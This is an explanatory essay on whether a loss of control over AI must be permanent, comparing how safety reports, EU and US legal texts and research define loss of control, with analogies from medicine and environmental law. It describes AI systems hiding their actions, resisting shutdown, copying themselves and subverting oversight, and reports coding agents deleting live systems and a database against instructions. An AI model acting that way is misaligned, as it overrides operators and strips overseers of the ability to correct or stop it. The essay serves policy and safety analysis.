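# Must a loss of control over AI be permanent? Reversibility as a defining criterion

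## What it means to lose control of AI, and why permanence is disputed

Loss of control over AI is a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop one or more AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments initiated after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener in the early days of computing. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now both place duties on developers concerning loss of control. Nobody has settled how long the situation must last to count as a loss of control.

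Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, starts acting against its instructions, and an engineer notices after an hour and shuts it down. In a second case, AI systems have spread to so many machines, and protect themselves so well, that nobody will ever shut them down. Some definitions count both cases as loss of control, while others count only the second because it is permanent.

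In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. One difference is whether a loss still counts if control can be regained. The EU's code can cover a loss that someone quickly reverses, while the 2025 safety report excludes such a case. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) also notes that the field has no agreed definition, and chooses a narrow one because the framework deals only with catastrophes.

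A recoverable episode is a loss of control that humans later reverse, however much effort or harm that involves, and an irrecoverable loss of control is one they never reverse. Regaining control means restoring the ability to direct, correct or stop the systems. It does not include repairing the damage, so humans could regain control of an AI system and still live for decades with the harm it did.

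### What control is

Much of the literature discusses losing control without explaining what people lose. To address this gap, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

Each part of the definition rules something out. Nobody controls faster-than-light travel, because the goal is unattainable. Nobody controls winning the lottery without cheating, because no one can bring about a win reliably. The goal must also not be inevitable, so humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise tomorrow whatever people do.

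Chin and colleagues separate the entity, meaning whoever sets the goals, from the system, meaning whatever the entity uses to achieve them. An entity may be a person, a company, a government or a loose community of researchers. A system may be a thermostat, or a fleet of trucks together with its drivers. To be in control, on their account, an entity needs four things:

- It can keep setting goals, and can change them when circumstances change.
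- Its system runs a working control loop: it senses what is happening, decides what to do, and acts.
- The system has enough capacity for the disturbances it meets. (The technical term, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is "requisite variety".) A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard.
- The goals of the system's parts fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company whose driver steals the cargo has lost control of that delivery, although the driver has not.

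AI can interfere with any of these. It can erode people's skill at making decisions, or flood a court with so much fabricated evidence that it can no longer do its work. Chin and colleagues argue that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control even if an AI does not gain it, as in the court example.

An entity that can still choose new goals can recover from many failures. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. Booking a later flight saves the holiday, while insisting on the original plan can ruin the whole trip. An entity that cannot choose goals at all is worse off, but even then the loss may be temporary. A coma and a fatal car crash both leave a person unable to set goals, but the coma patient may wake up. The loss looks equally complete in both cases when it happens, so whether it is permanent depends on what happens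 afterwards.

Some critics argue that humanity cannot lose control of its technology because it never had it. Chin and colleagues agree that no entity has absolute control of everything that affects it, but they compare ordinary control to that of a shepherd, who can use a dog to move a flock without steering each sheep. If people have this kind of control now, regaining control of AI would mean returning to imperfect but workable control, which is easier to achieve than complete control.

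### Who has lost control, and of what

Control in this sense always depends on who holds it and at what level. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy, from day-to-day operational goals, through tactical and strategic ones, up to the ideals that the other goals serve. Control can fail at a lower level while holding at a higher one. If a delivery truck skids off the road, the driver has lost control of the truck, but the company can still get the parcels delivered by sending another.

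In their notation, *g* is a goal, *s* is a system for pursuing it, and *f(g, s)* = yes when the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some *s* available for which *f(g, s)* = yes. It may well be in control of *g* but not of another goal, *h*.

Time does not appear in the formula, but is easy to add. An entity loses control of *g* when it no longer has any *s* that gives a yes. It regains control if such an *s* later becomes available, and the loss is irrecoverable if none ever does. The formula also covers both control over an AI system and control over the future, which discussions of AI tend to conflate. For control over an AI system, *g* is "this system does what we tell it, and stops when we tell it to". For control over the future, *g* is something people care about for its own sake, such as a reliable food supply or a say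 in how their society develops. Losing control over an AI system can lead to losing control over the future, though writers often assume this without showing how it would happen.

So an operator can lose control of an AI system while humanity keeps control of its future. In the hour-long case, the engineer lost control of one agent, the company may have lost some data, and everyone else lost nothing. Even in the case that never ends, software that nobody can ever fully remove may be only a permanent nuisance. The 2025 safety report offers the analogy of computer viruses, which have long been able to multiply in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without the internet collapsing. Calling a loss of control permanent therefore doesn't specify who has lost control or which goals they can no longer reach.

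A loss of control at one level of the hierarchy can also lead to a loss at the level above. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*, whose purpose was to carry passengers safely to New York. With four flooded compartments, the ship would have stayed afloat and probably completed the voyage, but the iceberg opened five and the crew lost the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, though late. Instead, well over half of them died. At each step, whether the loss spread to the next level depended on what protection remained above it.

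Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose some control through AI far short of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability), and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. On their account, even a chatbot that hands out discounts against company policy involves some loss of control. This broad account is useful for tracing causes and may be right as an analysis, but it makes "loss of control" a poor name for a disaster. Anyone who wants the phrase to mark something grave has to add a condition, which could concern level (humanity as a whole must have lost control), severity (many people must suffer badly), or permanence. Some of the disagreement over permanence seems to be about which of these conditions makes a loss of control grave.

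### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 safety report classifies loss of control by how it happens. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or by making themselves hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed them to do this, but the more common concern is misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers and users.

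In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight. They hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check properly, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Psychologists have documented this tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations complacently, and call it automation bias. Competition adds pressure to give up oversight, because a company or government that keeps humans in charge of every decision may fall behind one that does not.

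Most research concerns the active kind. The second edition of the safety report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and treats over-reliance mainly as a matter of human autonomy. That choice affects the debate about permanence because active and passive losses raise different obstacles to recovery. Systems that actively undermine control may also work against attempts to restore it. In a passive loss, no system need resist, and people could in principle start checking again. But a passive loss is not necessarily easier to reverse. Gruetzemacher describes how, after long dependence on AI, people may have lost the skills they need to survive without it or be unable to agree to switch it off.

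Passive loss is also harder to date. An agent disobeys an instruction at a particular moment, but a ministry that gradually stops questioning its software may never pass a point that anyone could identify as the loss. This makes it hard to say later whether the ministry has reversed it.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, report a further disagreement about why loss of control is bad. The more common view is that it is a hazardous state, bad because of the harm it may lead to. A minority view treats it as a harm in itself, whatever follows. Someone who holds the minority view has a reason to count even an hour without control. On the common view, an hour matters mainly because of what could have happened during it, and a longer loss of control matters more because harm has more time to occur.

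### Disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Disempowerment, a related term, is humanity's loss of the power to shape its own future, whether or not people survive. In the philosopher Adam Bales's account, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, AI systems might actively exercise power over humans, undermine people's power to get what they want, or come to play the key role in determining humanity's future. The term does not imply permanence, so writers who mean a lasting condition say "permanent disempowerment".

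An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The standard formulation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and has included permanence from early on. His *Existential Risks* (2002) classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as an "endurable" disaster, extremely horrible but one from which humanity could eventually recover. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists extinction and also outcomes that people survive, including a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) likewise includes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

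Loss of control overlaps with extinction and catastrophe but is distinct from both. Gruetzemacher notes that a loss which humans can never reverse need not end in extinction or even catastrophe, although it would probably lock in a worse future indefinitely. A loss that humans do reverse could still be catastrophic. For example, they might regain control of a hostile AI only by shutting down power grids and communications, and many people could die as a result.

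The most basic question is what counts as reversal. If humans contain an AI system but dormant copies survive on scattered devices and could restart when the containment ends, it is unclear whether humans have regained control or only interrupted its loss. It is equally unclear whether the loss has been reversed if control returns after two centuries, to people who never knew the world before it.

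A definition of loss of control that doesn't require permanence would include many minor failures, but one that does runs into a problem that Greaves raises about existential catastrophe. If a dictatorship used AI to take over the world and seemed very likely to last, someone judging the event soon afterwards still could not be certain that it was permanent. If the definition of existential catastrophe depends on how things actually turn out, they could not be certain that the takeover was one. Under a strict permanence test for loss of control, officials would likewise be unable to say with certainty that control had been lost during the emergency, when they need to identify it.

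Finally, the choice of definition changes the probability of losing control. Irrecoverable losses are a subset of all losses of control, and many losses are recoverable, so an irrecoverable loss cannot be more likely than a loss of any kind and may be far less likely. Two forecasters who agree about everything AI systems will do this century could still give very different estimates of how likely humans are to lose control, because they define the term differently.

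## What published definitions say about regaining control

The best-known official definitions of loss of control date from 2025 and 2026. Several set no condition about recovery. Others require that regaining control be difficult, but very few require that it be impossible. Most official definitions therefore allow a loss of control to be reversible.

### Definitions with no recovery condition

AI companies can use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Loss of control is one of four such risks that every signatory has to consider. The definition covers the dangers that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".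 It applies regardless of how long the inability lasts or what it would take to end it.

Reversibility appears in a different appendix, which lists six characteristics that can contribute to a risk being systemic. One is "Difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers persistent changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remediate, as well as changes that nobody can ever undo. A risk can be systemic without this characteristic, which concerns changes in the world more than control of a model.

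California's Senate Bill 53 does not define loss of control (full text in *California SB 53*, 2025, from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies). It does require developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". This clause applies only if the loss of control causes such harm, however long it lasts. A developer would have to report a model that nobody could stop for ten minutes if it injured a hospital patient in that time, but the clause would not cover a model that escaped permanently and hurt nobody.

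Another clause in the statute might cover a temporary loss of control. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The statute sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One route to such harm is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the statute does not require the evasion to be permanent. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update three of the statute's definitions, but all three concern which models and companies the law covers. Officials who review incident reports, and perhaps eventually courts, will probably have to decide what "loss of control" means.

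On 29 September 2025, the day California enacted its law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Congress bill *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In the U.S. Congress text, a loss-of-control scenario is one kind of "adverse AI incident", and the Department of Energy would have to evaluate how likely such incidents are. Stix and colleagues quote the definition, which has seven alternatives. An AI system meets it if the system:

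- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms; or
- otherwise behaves unpredictably, so as to be harmful to humanity.

Any one of these is enough to meet the definition, and only the last mentions harm. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that ignores an instruction but complies when the user repeats it. Few people would call that a loss of control, and a court or agency might well read the list more narrowly, but as the definition is worded, it doesn't matter whether control can be recovered.

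Two further definitions from 2025 limit the term to situations that could be catastrophic. Somani and colleagues, in an emergency-preparedness report for the research organisation RAND, define loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, produced a statement in Shanghai describing systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, but the Shanghai statement mentions it only as a possible result of losing control. If people regained control in time to avert the catastrophe, the episode would still have been a loss of control.

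Older safety-critical industries also use "loss of control" for events that people can recover from. Stix and colleagues found that in road safety it can mean a rotation of the car that takes it off the driver's intended path, and in aviation a departure from the intended flight path. For nuclear regulators it can mean losing track of a licensed radioactive source. A driver can correct a skid, and a lost source may be found. But the meanings vary so much, even within one industry, that Stix and colleagues found them of little help in deciding how the term should apply to AI.

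### Definitions that require recovery to be hard

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 defines a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. Under these definitions, control is lost when nobody can adjust or halt the system and nobody has a clear way to restore that ability.

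The 2025 wording excludes losses that people know how to reverse easily, but it does not require a loss to be permanent, because a path to regaining control can exist without being clear. Suppose engineers have no idea on Monday how to stop a runaway system, and on Friday one of them discovers a flaw that lets them shut it down. The situation met the definition on Monday, even though it turned out to be recoverable.

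The first *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 research agenda, has almost the same wording. It describes advanced systems, "such as AGI", that come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks.) Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

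The section on loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' second safety report, of February 2026, defines it as scenarios in which AI systems have escaped everyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This wording adds impossibility to the definition but does not require it, so an episode still counts if people regain control at enormous cost.

It is hard to find an official or institutional definition that explicitly requires regaining control to be impossible. The Gladstone Action Plan (2024), a set of policy proposals by Harris and colleagues, comes closest. In a passage quoted by Stix and colleagues, it describes an AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Taken literally, "all" means that no effort succeeds, now or later, but it could be read more loosely to mean that every effort so far has failed. The wording also refers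 to containing the AI's impact, which people might fail to do even after switching the AI off.

| Condition on recovery | Definition | Operative words | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Compliance with EU law |
| None | California's SB 53 (AGORA) | No definition; reportable when "causing death or bodily injury" | Incident reporting |
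| None | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", or any of six alternatives | Federal risk evaluation |
| None | RAND (2025) | "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" | Emergency planning |
| None | International Dialogues on AI Safety (2025) | "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks" | Experts' public statement |
| Must be hard | *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | "no clear path to regaining control" | Scientific assessment |
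| Must be hard | *Singapore Consensus* (2025) | "no clear path to regaining control" | Research agenda |
| Must be hard or impossible | Bengio and colleagues (2026) | "either extremely costly or impossible" | Scientific assessment |
| Must be impossible, read literally | Gladstone Action Plan (2024) | "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact" | Policy proposals |

### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 safety reports

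The 2025 wording depends on whether anyone can see a clear way to regain control, while the 2026 wording depends on what regaining control would actually take. The two usually give the same result, but they can differ.

| Situation | 2025 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| People know a cheap way to regain control | Excluded | Excluded |
| People know a way, but its cost is extreme | Unclear | Included |
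| Nobody knows a way, and none exists | Included | Included |
| Nobody knows a way at first, but someone soon finds a cheap one | Included until then | Excluded |

An example of the second row is a hostile AI that humans can stop only by shutting down power grids and communications. They have a clear path to regaining control, so on a literal reading of the 2025 definition they have not lost it. Stix and colleagues pointed out that the 2025 wording leaves open whether a scenario counts when regaining control is extremely difficult and costly but still possible. The 2026 wording settles this by counting such a scenario as a loss of control.

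The new wording is narrower in the fourth row. If the fix found on Friday was inexpensive, Monday's runaway system would not qualify, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, even though nobody knew that on Monday. Officials applying the definition on Monday would have to estimate the cost of a fix that had not yet been found. The cost may be meant to include the time spent searching and the harm done meanwhile, in which case some of these cases would qualify.

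Both wordings leave some cases open. Bengio and colleagues set no threshold for "extremely costly", which could refer to money, lives or lost services. It is also unclear whether control counts as recoverable when engineers understand a remedy but governments cannot agree to use it. One could say that people have a clear path and refuse to take it, or that regaining control is impossible in practice until governments agree.

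The 2026 report's executive summary and glossary still use the old wording, "no clear path to regaining control", and the glossary entry is almost word for word the 2025 definition. Neither the report's list of key developments since 2025 nor the updates in its loss-of-control section mention a new definition. The writers may well have thought the two phrases equivalent, taking "no clear path" to mean no path that anyone could reasonably accept. As written, though, the power-grid case is a loss of control in one part of the report and arguably not in another.

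The loss-of-control section can also fairly be read in two ways, with the cost of regaining control either as part of the concept or as a limit on what the section covers. The section's opening sentence makes this cost part of the definition. A few paragraphs later, Bengio and colleagues write that the section "focuses on particularly severe scenarios", those in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This suggests that milder loss-of-control scenarios exist but are not covered, whereas the opening sentence would exclude them from the definition.

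In November 2025, before the 2026 report used similar wording, Stix and colleagues interpreted the 2025 definition as covering only cases where regaining control is impossible or at least "very difficult and costly". Charlotte Stix was also in the writing group for the 2026 report, so this interpretation may have influenced its wording, though the similarity could be a coincidence.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish loss of control from present-day misbehaviour. Current systems sometimes produce outputs that conflict with the intentions of their developers or users, which the 2026 report covers in its section on reliability. A loss-of-control scenario would require systems that had substantially greater capabilities and used them in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked those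 capabilities. In the 2025 edition, they had reached the same judgement about the systems of that time.

This separation is based on what AI systems can do rather than on how hard it is to regain control, and the two tests could conflict. For example, a fairly simple AI agent might copy itself across the internet through a common software flaw, without any sophisticated plan to evade oversight, and cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars to remove. The episode would be a loss of control under the 2026 definition because of its cost, but the agent's capabilities would make it look more like a failure of reliability.

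### Whether the Code and the 2025 report really differ

Stix and colleagues focused on the Code and the 2025 report because both came out of broad consultation, and found that the two definitions differ on recovery. Their example is an AI coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. They conclude that this would meet the Code's definition but not the report's, because regaining control of the system was simple.

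The texts support the main finding, since the Code's definition contains no recovery condition and the report's does. The database example is less secure because it depends on how one reads "or" in "direct, modify, or shut down". If losing any one of these abilities is enough, the example qualifies, since the user could not reliably direct the system. If humans must have lost all three, it does not, because someone could still have shut the system down. Stix and colleagues take the first reading without discussing the second. Ordinary English also allows the second, since a person who has "lost the ability to read or write" has usually lost both abilities. But the first better fits the drafters' aim of having companies catch problems early, and "reliably" also suggests a low threshold.

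Even on the first reading, a company that signed the Code might not have to treat a wiped database as serious. If the appendix is unclear, signatories are to interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the impact must be able to spread at scale. One company's lost data would fall well short of this, but a model used by millions of people might meet the definition if it tended to delete data. The Code therefore excludes trivial cases based on the scale of the potential harm, while the report excludes them based on how hard it is to regain control.

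The Code's definition and the 2025 report's still differ over a short episode with grave consequences. Suppose a model disrupts hospitals across several countries for an afternoon, until its developer easily shuts it down. The risk of such an episode fits the Code's definition, and the episode's scale could make that risk systemic. Under the 2025 report, the episode would not be a loss of control, provided the developer knew from the start how to shut the model down.

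The Code's glossary defines a serious incident as "resolved" once the company has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. It still counts as an incident after it is resolved. The drafters evidently expected some serious incidents to end, and they did not require the harm to be fully repaired for an incident to count as resolved.

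### What each definition is for

The purposes of these texts explain part of the disagreement. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No developer could establish in that time that a loss of control was permanent, so requiring permanence would defeat the duty to report. California's legislators also did not require that control be difficult to regain. The statute's findings explain this omission better than the deadline does, since a developer knows fairly soon whether it has a clear way to regain control. In the findings, the legislators state that they want authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and an incident that the developer has already brought under control can reveal such a risk.

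Deadlines matter less for the Code's definition because companies assess the risks it covers in advance. A company could in principle estimate the chance of an irrecoverable loss of control before it releases a model. But the drafters had less need for a narrow definition, because the Code ties the depth of each assessment to the size of the risk. Signatories can put little effort into assessing a minor form of loss of control and much more into a serious one, and they can consider reversibility as one characteristic among several.

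The two safety reports survey evidence for policymakers and impose no duties. The 2026 report has separate sections on unreliable systems, loss of control and threats to human autonomy. Without a condition such as difficult recovery, much of the material on reliability would also belong under loss of control. The narrow definition therefore serves partly to keep these sections distinct, which is a reason for caution about using it in a law or an emergency plan.

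The overlap in personnel also suggests that a document's purpose affects how it defines loss of control. Yoshua Bengio chaired both safety reports and one of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter. Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the 2025 report, was a vice-chair for the Code. Within the same year, both presumably accepted a definition with a recovery condition in one document and a definition without it in another. Committees compromise, so this does not reveal how either of them would define loss of control, but it does make it less likely that the two wordings come from rival schools of thought.

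Purpose does not explain all the differences between definitions. RAND's and Gruetzemacher's both come from work on emergencies, but RAND's has no recovery condition and Gruetzemacher's is deliberately narrow. Usage also varies within research. Barrett and colleagues apply "loss of control" to concerns ranging from current risks to existential ones. Three legal or quasi-legal texts all omit recovery but differ widely in breadth. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could cover a single disobeyed instruction, SB 53 requires an injury, and the Code addresses risks on the scale of the EU market. SB 53 and the Code separate grave cases from minor ones by harm rather than by the difficulty of regaining control, and the bill hardly separates them at all.

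## Degrees of reversibility

The published definitions treat recovery as a single question of how hard it would be to regain control, but the effects of one event can differ in how reversible they are. Suppose an AI agent that orders supplies for a laboratory obtains a dangerous pathogen, and an accident there releases it. Staff regain control of the agent within hours by disconnecting it, but the epidemic takes two years to stop and kills three million people, whose deaths can never be undone.

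### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Someone who calls an event like this irreversible could mean any of four things:

- Nobody can stop the AI system.
- Nobody can stop the harmful process that the system began.
- Nobody can repair the damage.
- People could reverse what happened, but the cost is too high for them to try.

A loss of control is recoverable if people can regain control of the system, whether or not they can undo the harm. The laboratory's loss was therefore brief and recoverable, even though the epidemic continued and the deaths are permanent.

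Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use one term, "persistence", for both the system and the process. It covers how hard it is to prevent the AI system from taking further unintended and harmful actions, and how hard it is to interrupt the immediate harmful process the system has started. Persistence does not include repairing the damage. They compare the harm to a row of falling dominoes, where interrupting it means stopping the row partway, without standing the fallen dominoes back up.

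One component can be achieved without the other. In the laboratory, staff stopped the agent easily but could not stop the epidemic. The reverse can happen in the emergency response that Gruetzemacher describes. Responders first contain an AI system, which means taking away its capacity to operate freely, and only afterwards eliminate it. Between these steps, the harm has stopped, but the system may still resist instructions, so that nobody can yet direct or correct it.

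It may also be impossible to tell whether a reversal has worked. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls some losses irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, or because whatever people can do is not enough. He adds that outsiders can perhaps never know if it is enough. Similarly, engineers who have deleted every copy they could find of a rogue system may not know whether any remain, so they might have to act for years as if some did.

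### By whom, how soon and at what cost

Environmental lawyers and scientists have argued about irreversibility for decades, because treaties and statutes require special caution where damage might be irreversible. Even in that field the word is ambiguous. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Whether an act is irreversible therefore depends on how one describes it. A company that loses control of its servers on Tuesday can regain it on Wednesday, but it can't change the fact that it lacked control on Tuesday.

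Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each one only describes the world or also partly evaluates it. The same question applies to definitions of loss of control. Calling a loss "impossible" to reverse seems only to describe it, while calling it "extremely costly" to reverse requires judging which costs are extreme.

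#### Cost

In Sunstein's view, reversible and irreversible changes may lie on a continuum, and the useful question is how much reversal would cost. People can restore even a lost forest, though sometimes at a prohibitive price. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) adds that calling a change irreversible may mean that the people involved have decided reversing it would cost too much. Two governments could therefore agree on every technical fact about a runaway AI but disagree about whether the loss of control was irreversible, because they made different decisions about what cost was too high.

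Reversal can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein gives an example from climate policy, where cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which also carries irreversible risks. The conflict could be much sharper in an AI emergency. The infrastructure shutdowns that Gruetzemacher considers as a last resort would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so officials would have to weigh deaths they were sure to cause against a loss of control that might be permanent.

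#### Time

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has used two different time limits to define irreversibility, which Buhr and colleagues compare. In its fifth assessment report, the IPCC considered a changed state irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. In its sixth, it considered a changed state irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".

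The two tests can give different answers when applied by analogy to AI. If a self-copying agent spread over a weekend and took two years to remove, recovery would take hundreds of times longer than the loss, so the loss would be irreversible under the older test. Under the newer one, staff at a hospital that could not function for those two years might call it irreversible, while a historian interested in the coming century would not. The analogy is loose because the IPCC's tests cover only natural recovery. Control over AI might occasionally return without human effort, for instance if a runaway agent could no longer pay for computing power, but the main question is what people can do to restore it.

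Researchers have not agreed on a time scale for judging reversibility, even for the climate. Two influential studies in the review by Buhr and colleagues separate a political horizon of less than a century from an ethical horizon of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Of the 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part, about three quarters did not define either term. Some changes, such as extinction, are irreversible over any period, but most others are irreversible only relative to a chosen period.

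#### Agent

Doctors have had to be more exact, because many laws define death as the irreversible loss of certain bodily functions, and surgeons may take vital organs only from donors who are dead. Molina Pérez (2022), in *Brain death debates*, sets out three ways to read such a loss:

- It is absolutely irreversible if no present or future technique could ever reverse it.
- It is relatively irreversible if nobody can reverse it in a given setting, for lack of skill, equipment or other resources, though people elsewhere or later might.
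- It is permanent if it will not reverse by itself and the people who could reverse it will not do so, for example because the patient has refused treatment.

Most cardiac and respiratory arrests were irreversible in the nineteenth century because modern means of resuscitation did not exist. The limit of what can be reversed may still be moving. In 2019, as Molina Pérez recounts, researchers restored circulation to pigs' brains four hours after decapitation and found that some neurons still responded to stimulation. Doctors who call a loss irreversible usually know only that nobody present can reverse it, not that it is absolutely irreversible.

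According to *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation*, the neurologist James Bernat calls the loss of a function "irreversible" if no known technology can restore it and "permanent" if it will not return, which may be because doctors have decided not to attempt resuscitation. Every irreversible loss is permanent, but not every permanent loss is irreversible. In an example by Marquis, quoted in *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, Joe's heart stops beside a physician, Fred, who could save him but refuses because Joe is a rival. Joe's loss of circulation is permanent, although it was never irreversible.

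Applied to AI, this distinction separates two conditions that are usually both called "permanent". An irrecoverable loss of control is permanent in the medical sense, but it need not be irreversible. If governments know how to switch off a dangerous system but never agree to do it, humans never regain control, even though they could have done so at any time.

The choice of word also affects what people owe one another. Cole, in *The reversibility of death*, argues that recent medical definitions rely on "irreversible" for two incompatible advantages. A weak reading of the word makes it easy to be certain that the condition holds, while a strong reading frees doctors from any duty to keep trying. An official who declared a loss of control irreversible could make the same mistake. If the claim means only that no one is going to restore control, it may be easy to establish, but it gives no reason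 to stop trying.

### How severity and persistence come apart

Stix and colleagues define severity as how many people an event affects and how badly. Severity and persistence both come in degrees, and an event can be very high in one and very low in the other.

| | Easy to interrupt | Very hard or impossible to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm | A coding agent deletes a live service, and engineers restore it within a day | Self-copying software that nobody can fully remove, but that does little damage |
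| Mass harm | A military AI kills millions in an hour before its operators switch it off | Human extinction |

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports a real incident that matches the top left cell. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was supposed to fix a routine bug. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

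Software that nobody can remove resembles the computer viruses described in the 2025 safety report, which spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The harm to any one computer is reversible, since technicians can clean the machine and users can restore their files from a backup. Nobody can remove every copy of every virus from the world, but society lives with their presence because defenders limit the damage. An AI system that copied itself might be much harder to live with, since it could adapt to the defences.

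By contrast, a military system could do great harm during a brief loss of control. Suppose a country lets an AI system direct its missiles, and the system misreads a radar signal and attacks several cities, killing millions of people. If its operators cut the power within the hour, the loss of control is shorter than the coding agent's outage. A test based only on the difficulty of regaining control would therefore rank this event as less serious than the coding agent's harmless failure.

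In practice the two dimensions often rise together, since harm accumulates for as long as an event continues. Sunstein describes irreversibility as an amplifier of harm for a similar reason. A permanent loss is worse than a temporary loss of the same thing, but permanence hardly matters when the loss is minor, as with a wisdom tooth. On this view, a special rule against irreversible harm is part of a broader rule against serious harm. Sunstein had earlier proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome is a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it.

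### Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control

The taxonomy in *The Loss of Control Playbook* has three degrees, which Stix and colleagues derived from scenarios described by other writers. They started with 130 works by academics, international think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters. First, a passage had to explain, through a story or a detailed argument, how an AI system could bring about the outcome. Second, the scenario had to reasonably fit the definition of loss of control in the EU's Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 safety report or the first Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios passed both filters. Third, a scenario had to be concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, which left 12. About half of the estimates came from existing research on similar disasters, and Stix and colleagues made rough calculations for the rest.

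Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two describe engineered pandemics and two the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others concern a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The estimated damage runs from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so Stix and colleagues converted it to a logarithmic scale. If *D* is the damage in dollars, then

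score = 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

Damage of $1 scores 0, damage of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds almost 7 points. A graph then plots the severity of each scenario against its persistence.

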